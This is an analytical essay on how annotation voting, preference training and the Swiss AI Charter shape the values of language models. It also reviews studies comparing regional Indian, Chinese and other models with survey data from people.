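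These figures partly reflect how the project selected tweets. For Zulu and several other languages, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and for Kinyarwanda native speakers collected all the tweets by hand. Muhammad and colleagues think this raised agreement, presumably because fewer borderline cases were included. Politics alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores for Somali and Tigrinya, because most hateful tweets in Kinyarwanda attacked people over politics too, as they did in those two languages.

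A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, but it can erase a minority's view. Suppose one speaker in ten finds a certain tweet hateful. If a project picks three speakers at random, at least two of them will find it hateful only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), so the tweet will almost always get the same label as one that nobody finds hateful. In practice, projects don't choose annotators at random. Only three people annotated the Hausa tweets, and if all three had come from the north, they might have unanimously judged *aboki* friendly.

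Deciding by vote is worst for small groups who are the targets of abuse, because they have the fewest votes but may be the best at recognising the abuse. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically and want native or near-native speakers to check the results.

It also matters whether people can reopen a decision. A member who loses a vote on Masakhane's agenda can raise the matter at another meeting, but an annotator can't change a label's effect on a model that is already trained.

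### What preference training does to a split

Ordinary preference training also counts votes, and then exaggerates the result. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the two reward scores, r_A and r_B (exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

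Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the annotators chose A, the best fit makes this probability equal to p. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the pooled preference. Nothing in it depends on who the annotators were.

Suppose 1,000 annotators from two groups compare the same two responses, A and B. In the first group, 80% prefer A, and in the second, 90% prefer B.

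| | Annotators | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Group two | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 1,000 | 730 | 270 |

The pooled preference for A is 73%, so the gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 0.995.

The developer then trains the language model on these scores, with a penalty, β, for departing from its starting behaviour. The model that makes the best trade-off between reward and penalty has these odds:

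odds of A to B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

If the model was equally likely to give A or B at the start, the result depends only on the reward gap and the penalty.

| Penalty (β) | Odds of A to B | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.3 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | About 20,900 to 1 | 99.995% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the model gives B about once in 21,000 responses. The rest of the time it gives A, even to members of group two, only 10% of whom want it. Real models choose among far more than two responses and rarely reach the theoretical optimum, so the effect is usually less extreme.

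A penalty of 1 reproduces the pooled split but doesn't help group two much. Its members would still get A 73% of the time, because the model has no information about who is asking.

Recruiting more people from group two, or giving each of them more weight, can reverse the result. If the two groups count equally, the pooled preference for A drops to 45%. With a penalty of 0.1, the trained model then gives A only about 12% of the time, so the 720 people in group one who prefer A usually don't get it. Whether each person or each group should count equally can't be calculated. The developer decides this, perhaps without noticing, when choosing the annotators.

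### A separate reward model for the minority

A developer could instead train a separate reward model for group two. With the same penalty, a language model trained with that reward model would give B almost every time. This suits 90 of the group's members but ignores the preferences of the other ten. Re³Culture found differences within countries, which suggests that most real groups would also contain people who disagree with the majority.

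Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, propose a more cautious way to build these models. They take a reward model trained on broad preference data, which they call the global model, and use it to sort a country's preferences. They discard choices that the global model would also have made, since these reveal little that is distinctive about the country. They then train on the remaining choices, but give less weight to those that conflict most strongly with the global model:

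weight = exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β), up to a maximum of 1

Here the scores come from the global model, and β is a separate setting that controls how sharply the weights fall. In the example, the global model scores A 0.995 higher than B, so if β is 1, the choice of a group-two member who prefers B has a weight of 0.37. The ten members who prefer A agree with the global model, so the filter would normally discard their choices. The method would therefore make group two look unanimous about this pair and reduce the pair's influence on training.

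Oh and colleagues tested the method on PRISM's ratings from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. With one of their two starting models, ordinary training on a country's data predicted 62.1% of that country's choices on average, and the full method predicted 62.7%. For choices distinctive to a country, the average rose from 27.4% with ordinary training to 40.6% with the full method. A version tuned for overall accuracy predicted 63.4% of all choices but only 28.7% of the distinctive ones.

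Oh and colleagues note that a higher score on distinctive choices isn't always better, because the model may have absorbed skewed or undesirable preferences. They also argue that the more a choice conflicts with the global model, the more likely it is to be a mistake. That may be true of careless clicks, but a community could conflict most strongly with the global model on the matters it cares about most. For example, if the global model strongly favours secular advice about grief, a devout annotator's sincere choice of a religious reply would receive very little weight.

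### Keeping every label

Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that developers should stop treating a lack of consensus as a problem to fix. They point to WikiBench, which lets Wikipedia's community curate data while preserving the ambiguity that a single label would hide. Uli and AfriHate similarly published each annotator's labels, so other researchers can combine them differently or train a model to predict how much people will disagree about a post.

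Published labels can only record the views of people who saw the post. If one speaker in ten finds a tweet hateful, three random annotators will include at least one such person 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time, publishing all three labels shows no more of the minority's view than publishing the majority label would. Uli had a tighter budget, and about four-fifths of its posts have a label from only one person.

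Arora and colleagues also went back to majority labels when they tested models on their data. They trained the models on posts with one annotator and tested them on posts with several, counting the majority's answer as correct. The better of the two models did best in Tamil and worst in English, on a score that balances the two possible answers. Since the Tamil annotators also agreed most, part of the difference may come from how consistent the labels were. Arora and colleagues say they want to find methods that don't flatten disagreement.

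Keeping every label also creates a privacy problem for small communities. Uli's developers removed annotators' names from the labels, but all but one of the annotators are co-authors, and each language had only five or six annotators. Someone who knows the group might be able to guess who gave an unpopular answer.

Publishing annotators' labels postpones the decision about what a tool should do. Uli's licence lets anyone reuse the data if they give credit, so a company could keep only the majority labels, and the annotators who disagreed may never find out.

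### The Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Apertus tried to settle contested questions by writing down shared principles. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain that existing reward models capture general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, but not the values of a particular population. They kept an existing reward model for ordinary prompts and created a separate process for controversial ones.

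The developers first had to decide which prompts were controversial. They used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rate each prompt from 0 to 3 by how much the answer would depend on a person's ideology. A question about the capital of France rates 0, and one about whether parents may withdraw their children from certain lessons rates 3. The developers checked the method against 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two universities behind the project.

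The volunteers often disagreed about which prompts were controversial, and were unanimous on only 52% of items. Qwen matched the human labels 73% of the time, which is respectable given that any two volunteers agreed 66% of the time. The final collection had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones, including some from PRISM. If Qwen mistook a controversial prompt for an ordinary one, the charter wasn't used to score the responses to it.

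The charter, dated August 2025, has 11 articles and is just over two pages long. It draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and direct democracy. Its topics include accuracy, courtesy, preventing harm, human control over AI and the effects on future generations. When values conflict, Article 5 requires the AI to admit the conflict, explain any compromise, avoid established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, and choose the least invasive option that achieves the essential aims.

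Several Llama and Qwen models then responded to the controversial prompts as various characters, including one based on the charter, and an early version of Apertus wrote ten more responses. Qwen3-32B read the whole charter and rated each response from 1 to 9, then compared the five best in pairs. The developers used these ratings to train Apertus.

The training method turned each rating into a percentile by comparing it with the ratings of Apertus's own ten responses. A percentile preserves the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their ratings. A response that barely beats all ten therefore earns the same reward as one that beats them easily, so a slight preference by the judge can influence training as much as a strong one.

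#### The survey

To check the charter, the developers recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. They report using the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check, but the published percentages better fit a group of about 185 people. Participants read each article in full and rated to what extent AI chatbots should follow it, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

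| Article | Always | Usually | Neutral or unsure | Agreement without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 24.9% | 5.9% | 97.5% |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 61.8% | 26.3% | 6.0% | 92.6% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 26.5% | 7.6% | 94.9% |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5% | 26.5% | 9.7% | 93.6% |

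Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3% across the charter's 11 articles, though the 11 rates they list average 96.4%. The lowest was 92.6%, for Article 6, which tells the AI not to give licensed medical, legal or financial advice. These rates exclude people who chose "neutral". Including them makes the lowest rate 86%, for Article 9, which is still very high. The developers concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

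Participants also ranked the articles by importance. They put the article on knowledge and reasoning first by a wide margin, and considered preventing harm and human agency important too. They ranked collective decision-making, the long term, and Article 5, on resolving value conflicts, lower. Article 5 matters most when the other articles conflict. Its lower rank doesn't mean participants rejected it, since some article has to rank low and 97.5% of those with an opinion agreed with it.

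The Swiss survey's sample was small, and the published results aren't broken down by language or political view, so we can't tell whether, for example, French and German speakers differed. The question also didn't distinguish between personally liking a principle and accepting it as fair for a whole country, though someone might accept a principle they dislike. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) separated these in a survey of 101 people about two AI charters. Half the participants said which charter they preferred personally and which they preferred for the American population. The others answered similar questions about single principles. The Swiss survey offered no rival charter, so it couldn't show whether people would have liked different principles just as much.

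### Do shared principles settle disputes?

Two people who answered "always" to all 11 articles could still disagree about whether parents may withdraw their children from certain lessons. A father who objects to sex education could cite Article 8, under which the AI should respect individual and collective agency and avoid paternalism. A teacher could cite Article 4, which protects minors, and argue that ignorance puts children at risk.

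The father and the teacher can still disagree under Article 5. He may think the least invasive option is to let his daughter stay at home, while the teacher may think it is to have her attend and let him object. They may also disagree about which harm is "established". The charter gives more guidance on how the AI should answer them. Under other clauses, it should acknowledge several viewpoints and avoid taking sides too soon. An answer that fairly explains both positions would follow these clauses and come close to Overton pluralism.

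Some articles do settle concrete questions. Article 6 bars the chatbot from giving a personal diagnosis, even to a user who has no doctor and might want one. Its specificity probably helps explain why it had the lowest agreement. But the much vaguer Article 9 had the second-lowest, so we can't assume that people agree only because principles are vague.

A better test would be to show people two reasonable responses to the same contested question and ask which one follows the charter. If they split evenly, their agreement on the principles would give little guidance on how the model should answer. The survey did not include this step, and Qwen3-32B made the comparisons instead.

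Qwen was instructed to reply with a number and not to think or explain. The charter numbers its clauses so that a judge can tie its ratings to the text, but without an explanation nobody can see which clauses decided a score. If autonomy and safety conflict, the balance between them depends on what Qwen learned in training. The instruction also left out the participants' ranking of the articles.

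The developers tested whether Qwen's ratings were sensible. They had it make good responses worse, one step at a time, by adding factual errors, bad logic or irrelevant material, then checked whether the scores fell. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad response, but not whether it would choose as Swiss people would between two good responses with different values.

Qwen's Chinese origin makes it an awkward fit for a project about Swiss values, but it doesn't prove that the ratings favoured Chinese views. An American model used as the judge would raise the same question. The developers had practical reasons to use Qwen, which narrowly beat three other models at recognising controversial prompts. Residents who accept the charter but would weigh its articles differently from Qwen are the most likely to lose out, because the survey counts them as supporters and the scores give them nothing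 to object to.

### Revising the charter

The developers called the charter version 1.0 and planned to open it to other institutions and communities through a process they described as democratised. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a set of slides by Schlag, one of the project's leaders, describes the charter as "our current view" of how AI models should behave. The slides, presented while the next version of Apertus was still in training, also describe training without direct human feedback, with several open-weight AI models as judges. Using several models reduces the influence of any one of them, but it may not add much variety, since all 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' tests leaned towards the same values.

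Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the new version follows the charter more closely, and the charter is now called the Apertus Charter. The announcement mentions no changes to the articles and no new survey. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that helps run the project, says version 1.5 incorporates feedback from the first release.

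Public consultation would not necessarily give residents much control, because the developer decides what to do with their views. Peter and Devlin discuss an earlier exercise in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to a charter for Anthropic's models. The organisers merged the contributions into one set of principles. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's version had little overlap with its own, but it adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models.

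Anthropic has replaced its charter more than once. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes a participatory charter for sovereign models, notes that the original had fewer than 350 words and that Anthropic chose its principles ad hoc, for research. A charter that residents could amend would need rules for proposing a change, voting on it and deciding whether a language minority can block it. Switzerland has long political experience with such rules, but the Apertus charter includes none for its own amendment.

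In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton made Apertus 1.5 available in its AI assistant, Lumo. Anchisi reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (2026) that the partnership gives researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. This should help them find responses that annoy or confuse people. But Lumo's users chose a commercial product, and a complaint about one answer doesn't show how that user would balance autonomy against safety, or whether other Swiss residents would agree.

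## Do regionally built models express different values?

The developers of Apertus wrote a charter to give their model Swiss values. Most developers of regional models only train a base model further on text in local languages and hope that this makes it reflect some of the local culture. The makers of Nanda, a Hindi model, said it would help "usher in a culturally-aware AI era". Researchers can check whether this training works by giving a model survey questions that people have already answered and comparing the answers.

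Agarwal and colleagues compared six models built for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral 3.1 and GPT-4o. Four of the Indian models started from a global model in the study or a close relative of one, so comparing each with its global counterpart shows roughly what the regional training changed. Two of the tests covered values and two covered practices.

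### The cultural map

The first test placed each model on Inglehart and Welzel's map of values, which runs from traditional to secular-rational on one axis and from survival to self-expression on the other. Each model answered the ten World Values Survey questions behind the map 100 times, under ten differently worded instructions, and a standard formula turned the answers into a point. India lies towards the traditional and survival ends.

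Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each model's answers were from India's and compared that with the distance between India and the United States. When they asked the questions in English and didn't mention a country, all six Indian models gave answers further from India's than those of the United States were.

A model can be far from India in any direction, so this distance doesn't mean the models express American values. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as India but closer to Western countries on self-expression, while Gajendra was about level with India on self-expression but closer to Western countries on tradition. Asking the questions in Hindi brought the Indian models 18% closer to India on average, but mostly by moving them towards the United States.

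Sarvam-M did best of the six models. Under some prompts, the values it expressed were closer to India's than US values are, although they were still closer to US values than to India's. Its base model, Mistral 3.1, was closer to India's values than Sarvam-M was, so the regional training doesn't seem to explain the result.

### Public opinion

A point on a map shows only a model's average position. The second test compared the whole spread of answers to 94 Pew survey questions that Indians and Americans answer quite differently. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gives to each possible answer, then calculated how similar this spread is to the spread of answers in a country. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so identical spreads score 1.

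They then defined an alignment differential:

differential = similarity to Indian answers − similarity to US answers

A negative number means that the model leans towards the United States. The same number means more on some questions than on others, because a model has little room to lean either way when the two countries nearly agree. The normalised version allows for this:

normalised differential = differential / (1 − similarity between Indian and US answers)

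In an invented example, a model's similarity on one question is 0.55 to the Indian answers and 0.66 to the American ones, a differential of −0.11. If the similarity between the two countries is 0.5, the normalised differential is −0.11 / 0.5, or −0.22. A model that copied the American answers exactly would have a similarity of 1 to the United States and 0.5 to India, which gives −0.5 / 0.5, or −1. The model in the example therefore leans 22% as far towards the United States as one that copied the American answers.

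Sarvam-M's actual result was also a 22% tilt towards the United States, slightly more than its base model's. Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned the same way, and the other three Indian models were close to neutral. None leaned clearly towards India when prompted in English. Agarwal and colleagues count neutrality as a failure for a model made for one country, though they think it could be desirable in a global model.

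The tilt does not measure how similar a model is to either country. The table gives the average similarities for the four Indian models with a known base in the study.

| Base model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian answers | Similarity to US answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
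| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |

All four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than their base models were, and only Sarvam-M's tilt towards the United States grew. Indian and American answers had an average similarity of 0.48, and Nanda, Airavata, Gajendra and Aryabhatta were all more similar to India than that. An average American is therefore a better stand-in for India than any Indian model on the cultural map, but not on this test.

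This is weak evidence that regional training succeeded, because a model can get closer to Indian opinion just by spreading its probability more evenly across the possible answers. On military rule, for example, Indians were widely divided, while most Americans chose "very bad". A model that gave each of the five possible answers, including a refusal, a probability of 20% would have a similarity above 0.85 to the Indian answers and about 0.6 at most to the American ones. Something like this may have happened with Airavata. Its similarity to the Indian answers was 0.58 under all four kinds of prompt that the researchers tried, and it did little better than guessing on questions about etiquette.

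Sarvam-M is more capable, and its answers to individual questions look more like opinions. When asked how much of a danger Iran's government is to the Middle East and world peace, it gave 48% each to "great danger" and "moderate danger". Among Americans, 51% had chosen "great danger" and 37% "moderate danger", while most Indians had said it was a small danger or none.

### Facts and etiquette

The first test of practices used multiple-choice questions about customs, 46 on India and 20 on the United States. All 12 models did better on the American questions, but that alone is weak evidence because the Indian questions may have been harder. Comparing each Indian model with its base avoids this problem, since both answered the same questions. On the Indian questions, Aryabhatta improved on its base, from 50% to 53%. The other three did worse than their bases: Sarvam-M fell from 81% to 79%, Airavata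 from 57% to 52% and Gajendra from 57% to 45%.

In the other test, the models read a description of a social situation and judged whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neither". In one example, Emily is at a friend's house in India and passes the salt using only her left hand. Mistral 3.1 correctly answered "no", and Sarvam-M answered "yes". Each question had three versions. The first named only the country, the second added a relevant value such as respect for hygiene, and the third stated the rule itself.

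| What the question stated | India: Mistral 3.1 | India: Sarvam-M | US: Mistral 3.1 | US: Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 61% | 35% | 56% | 60% |
| Country and a value | 70% | 48% | 79% | 68% |
| The rule itself | 78% | 64% | 88% | 77% |

When the question named only the country, Sarvam-M scored 26 percentage points lower than its base model on Indian etiquette, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Part of the loss seems to be general, because Sarvam-M also did worse for both India and the US when the question spelled out the rule, and applying a stated rule doesn't require knowing any customs. The researchers also counted unusable answers as wrong, which penalises a model that is bad at following instructions. But a general decline can't explain the whole loss, because Sarvam-M's score on American etiquette rose slightly in the hardest version of the question.

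There were only 29 Indian situations, so a 26-point fall amounts to seven or eight of them. The models answered each question 30 times, which makes the score for these situations more precise but doesn't make it more representative of other situations. Mistral 3.1 was also an unusually high baseline, as GPT-4o scored 53% on the same Indian questions. The fall might well have been smaller with a different set of situations.

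### Writing with Indian users

People seldom give a chatbot a survey. To see how the models behave in ordinary use, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write about their favourite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

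This study found a small positive result for the Indian model. The researchers used an OpenAI program that represents the meaning of a text as numbers to measure how similar each assisted essay was to the unassisted ones on the same subject. The average similarity was 0.559 for essays written with GPT-4o and 0.575 for those written with Sarvam-M, an estimated difference of 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.029). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the statistical model accounted for differences between the four subjects but not for each person having written four texts.

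For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, came from outside India. It did better on festivals, typically suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one person chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed a barbecue, which is an American custom for the Fourth of July.

A foreign suggestion isn't necessarily a bad one, since plenty of Indians like pizza. But a writer who keeps getting foreign suggestions may find it quicker to accept one than to explain a local dish. The study measured this influence over only four short texts.

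### Chinese and American models

The Indian models in this study were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). China has much larger models, and its government requires them to embody "core socialist values". If developing a model in a country gives it that country's values, the effect should be easier to find in Chinese models.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys. The first had 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The second had 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,000 for the second. They standardised each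 person's and each model's ratings so that the comparison reflected only relative priorities, not a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

All 20 models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by 0.30 on average. This gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones (about 0.285 versus 0.315). On the moral survey, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference when the models weren't assigned a national role.

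A few questions account for much of the gap. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to the Americans', and Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

The test left out the questions on which Chinese models seem most likely to differ. The World Values Survey has no Chinese responses to some of its questions about security and political systems, so Haslett and colleagues could not use them. A Chinese model might answer questions about divorce much as Americans do and still follow its government's line on one-party rule. The moral survey also separates the two populations poorly, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. But the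 models' answers were closer to Americans' by a much larger margin.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, reached a similar conclusion about China with a different survey. They gave eight models Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores a culture on six dimensions, and added up the differences between each model's scores and each country's. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight were closest to the United States, including both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek V3.1 differed from the United States by less than nine points per dimension. The DeepSeek models were also the furthest from China, by an average of more than 40 points per dimension.

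Country of origin didn't predict the other models' values any better. The American models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and the French model Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries, including France.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the country where their developers are based. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. Each statement had a score showing what agreement would imply on one or more of Hofstede's dimensions. For example, the American models mostly agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", which counted as rejecting unequal power, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

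Their main comparison used only statements on which the two national groups gave different answers. This is a reasonable way to find out what the groups disagree about, but it exaggerates how different they are. The next table gives each model's average over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
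|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and distinct gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On five of the six dimensions, the average for the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, differs from the average for the two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, in the direction that surveys of people would predict. On the sixth, uncertainty avoidance, the two averages are almost identical. But the differences are small, and models from the same country can differ by more. The largest difference between the averages is 0.23, on long-term orientation, where GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 differ by 0.91. DeepSeek and Qwen differ by 0.81 on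 indulgence.

Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek often resembles the American models. They suggest that the two Chinese models may capture different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers may have had international users in mind. Two models per country are too few to separate the influence of a country from that of a company.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Negru and colleagues mainly asked whether Chinese and American models differ from each other, and there is some evidence that they do. Haslett and colleagues asked whether Chinese models are closer to Chinese people than to Americans, and found that they are not. Both findings can hold because a Chinese model can express slightly less American values than American models do, but still much more American values than Chinese people do.

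### Is separate training data the explanation?

Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, suggests another way to reconcile such results. A model's origin may affect how it represents the world only if its training data is largely separate from Western text. Indian models inherit what their global base models learned from the English-language web, but a model trained almost entirely on Chinese text might not have that influence.

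The main evidence for the second half of this proposal comes from Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*. They wrote 200 questions about individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. One question was whether an employee should put a groundbreaking personal project ahead of helping the team meet a deadline. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism, and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored −0.89. For acceptance of hierarchy, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE Bot scored 0.76.

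These gaps are far larger than any in the other studies, but the study has serious weaknesses. In describing their method, the researchers say only that they chose a leading Chinese model, "e.g.," ERNIE Bot or a model from Alibaba, which leaves some doubt about what they tested. They also asked each model each question only once, even though the answers were partly random. Even if the result is right, it concerns one pair of models that differ in much more than their training data.

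Shahid's own experiment looked at how models describe the Middle East. It drew on the literary scholar Edward Said, who argued that Western writing treats the region as uniform, passive and in need of outside explanation. Shahid held 140 conversations in English with GPT-4 and 140 with Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi whose training data includes Arabic. Claude, Anthropic's model, scored each conversation from 0 to 3 on seven such patterns, where 3 meant the pattern organised the whole response.

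Falcon was developed in the region but scored worse than GPT-4, averaging 2.18 compared with 1.73, where lower is better. It scored higher in 104 of the 140 pairs of conversations. The largest difference was in portraying people in the region as passive. GPT-4 was slightly worse on one pattern, dismissing local forms of authority. When asked how citizens take part in political debate, for instance, GPT-4 mainly described restriction and surveillance in the Middle East, whereas Falcon described people who argue and resist within limits.

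Shahid doesn't conclude that regional development made Falcon worse. Falcon is much smaller than GPT-4, and small models tend to write in broader generalisations, which count against a model on this scale. A Western model of the same size might have scored just as badly, and Shahid calls that comparison the most important next step. Falcon also answered only in English, so we can learn little from the results about what an Arabic speaker would get from it.

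Shahid puts more trust in a result on which the two models barely differed. Both treated Western ways of analysing politics as neutral and universal, and GPT-4 scored 2.49 and Falcon 2.58 for this pattern. Both models may have absorbed the same Western sources, or the scorer may give almost any English-language political analysis a high score for this pattern. No independent human coders checked the scores, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

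The experiment could not test the full proposal because neither model had training data that was separate from Western text. Haslett and colleagues' tests of ten Chinese models are more informative, and they make the proposal look doubtful. One of the ten was ERNIE 4.5, a successor to the model that supposedly showed Chinese values, and its answers on the moral survey were also closer to Americans' answers.

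A defender could reply, and may well be right, that Chinese companies' data isn't separate either, because they now train on a great deal of English text and perhaps on the output of American models. But developers rarely publish their training data, and if we can only infer that a model's data is separate from its local values, the proposal explains nothing. To test it, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on different shares of local text and measure how their answers differ.

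The choice of training data may matter more than where a developer is based. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek deliberately removed text reflecting specifically American views from the training data for its V2 model, which then did worse on tests of alignment with the United States. Even so, a small version of DeepSeek-V2 was among the models that Haslett and colleagues found closer to Americans in their moral priorities. Krutrim-2 also leaned towards American opinion, although Agarwal and colleagues believe that an Indian company trained it from scratch.

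### Newer models and other regions

These comparisons all tested an earlier generation of models. Yao and colleagues included newer regional models when they tested whether language models can stand in for survey participants. They used LLM-jp-4 and a version of Swallow for Japan, EXAONE 4.5 and A.X 4.0 Light for South Korea, and SEA-LION 4.5 for Singapore. Some of these are also built on foreign models. The Swallow version builds on an open model from OpenAI, and the SEA-LION version on Alibaba's Qwen.

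Yao and colleagues compared models with countries on Schwartz's ten basic values. They subtracted each respondent's average rating from that respondent's rating of each value, leaving only relative priorities, and then averaged the gaps between the model's profile and the country's. The regional models, like the global ones, matched a country less well than random subsets of its real participants did, even when the prompt named a culture or described a person.

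That standard is hard to meet because the researchers compared each subset, which contained 20% to 80% of a country's participants, with the full sample it was drawn from. A new group of Japanese participants would probably have matched less closely. The result is a good reason not to replace Japanese participants with a Japanese model, but it doesn't by itself show whether a Japanese model represents Japan better than GPT-5.5, one of the global models in the same study.

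The regional models in all these studies come from Asia, if Abu Dhabi is included, so African or Latin American models may not behave the same way. A developer working in Hausa or Guaraní has much less text to train on than one working in Hindi or Japanese, so training might change the base model's values even less. But a project that has to collect its text from speakers may end up with more local content than one that can translate millions of English examples.

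### How far to trust the measures

Studies of GPT-4 show how much the result can depend on the method. Fenech-Borg and colleagues found its values close to American ones, and Luther and Brown found them closest to Iran's. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a third study, in which GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. All three studies used Hofstede's dimensions, but they differed in their questions, their prompts, the countries they compared and perhaps the version of GPT-4.

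The formula for each dimension in Hofstede's questionnaire includes a constant that the researcher chooses, a problem *Calibrated to Whom?* also describes. If a model's answers give a score of 10 before the constant is added, the model scores 40 with a constant of 30 and 60 with a constant of 50. If one country's published score is 40 and another's is 60, the researcher's choice determines which country the model resembles. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of each scale at 50, which is a reasonable convention, but their distances would change under another one. Differences between two groups that answered the same questionnaire are safer because the constant cancels out, so Yao and colleagues left it out.

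Multiple-choice surveys have a broader weakness. *Calibrated to Whom?* notes that a model forced to choose an option may answer differently than it would in its own words, and that small changes of wording can alter its choice. Shahid cites work showing that the order of the options can also shift a model's apparent values. Agarwal and colleagues guarded against this by using up to 24 orders for each question, and Haslett and colleagues repeated each survey 20 times per condition. Repetition reduces chance variation, but it can't show whether a model that picks "never justifiable" on a survey would say the same to a user who asked for advice about a divorce.

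The number of topics a test covers also matters. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single World Values Survey question to test whether models from three parts of the world favour their home countries. It uses that question partly because countries' answers cover nearly the whole scale. This makes the question good for distinguishing countries, but a model could resemble its home country on that subject and no other. The cultural map is broader, with ten questions, but these were also chosen to distinguish whole societies and may miss differences among people within a society.

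A national average also combines a country's communities into one figure. If a model trained by a company in Bengaluru moved closer to India's average, that would be weak evidence that it had moved closer to Tamil speakers, Muslims or people in the countryside. It could even have moved further from some of them. None of the studies of Indian or Chinese models broke down its results by groups like these.

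Despite these problems, there is fairly good evidence that unprompted models lean towards American answers. The lean appears in different surveys, in several languages and in models from many companies. It is much less certain how large the lean is and how closely the models' answers match what Americans really think. It would be safer to say that the models share a set of broadly liberal views that are more common among Americans than among Indians or Chinese people.

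### Local data or local control?

None of these studies separates the effect of community control from the effect of local-language data. Each groups its models by the country of their developers or users, and none examines who chose the training text, judged the responses or approved the release. The comparisons between Indian models and their base models don't isolate the effect of Indian-language text either, because the Indian models' developers also changed the instructions the models learned from and the training method.

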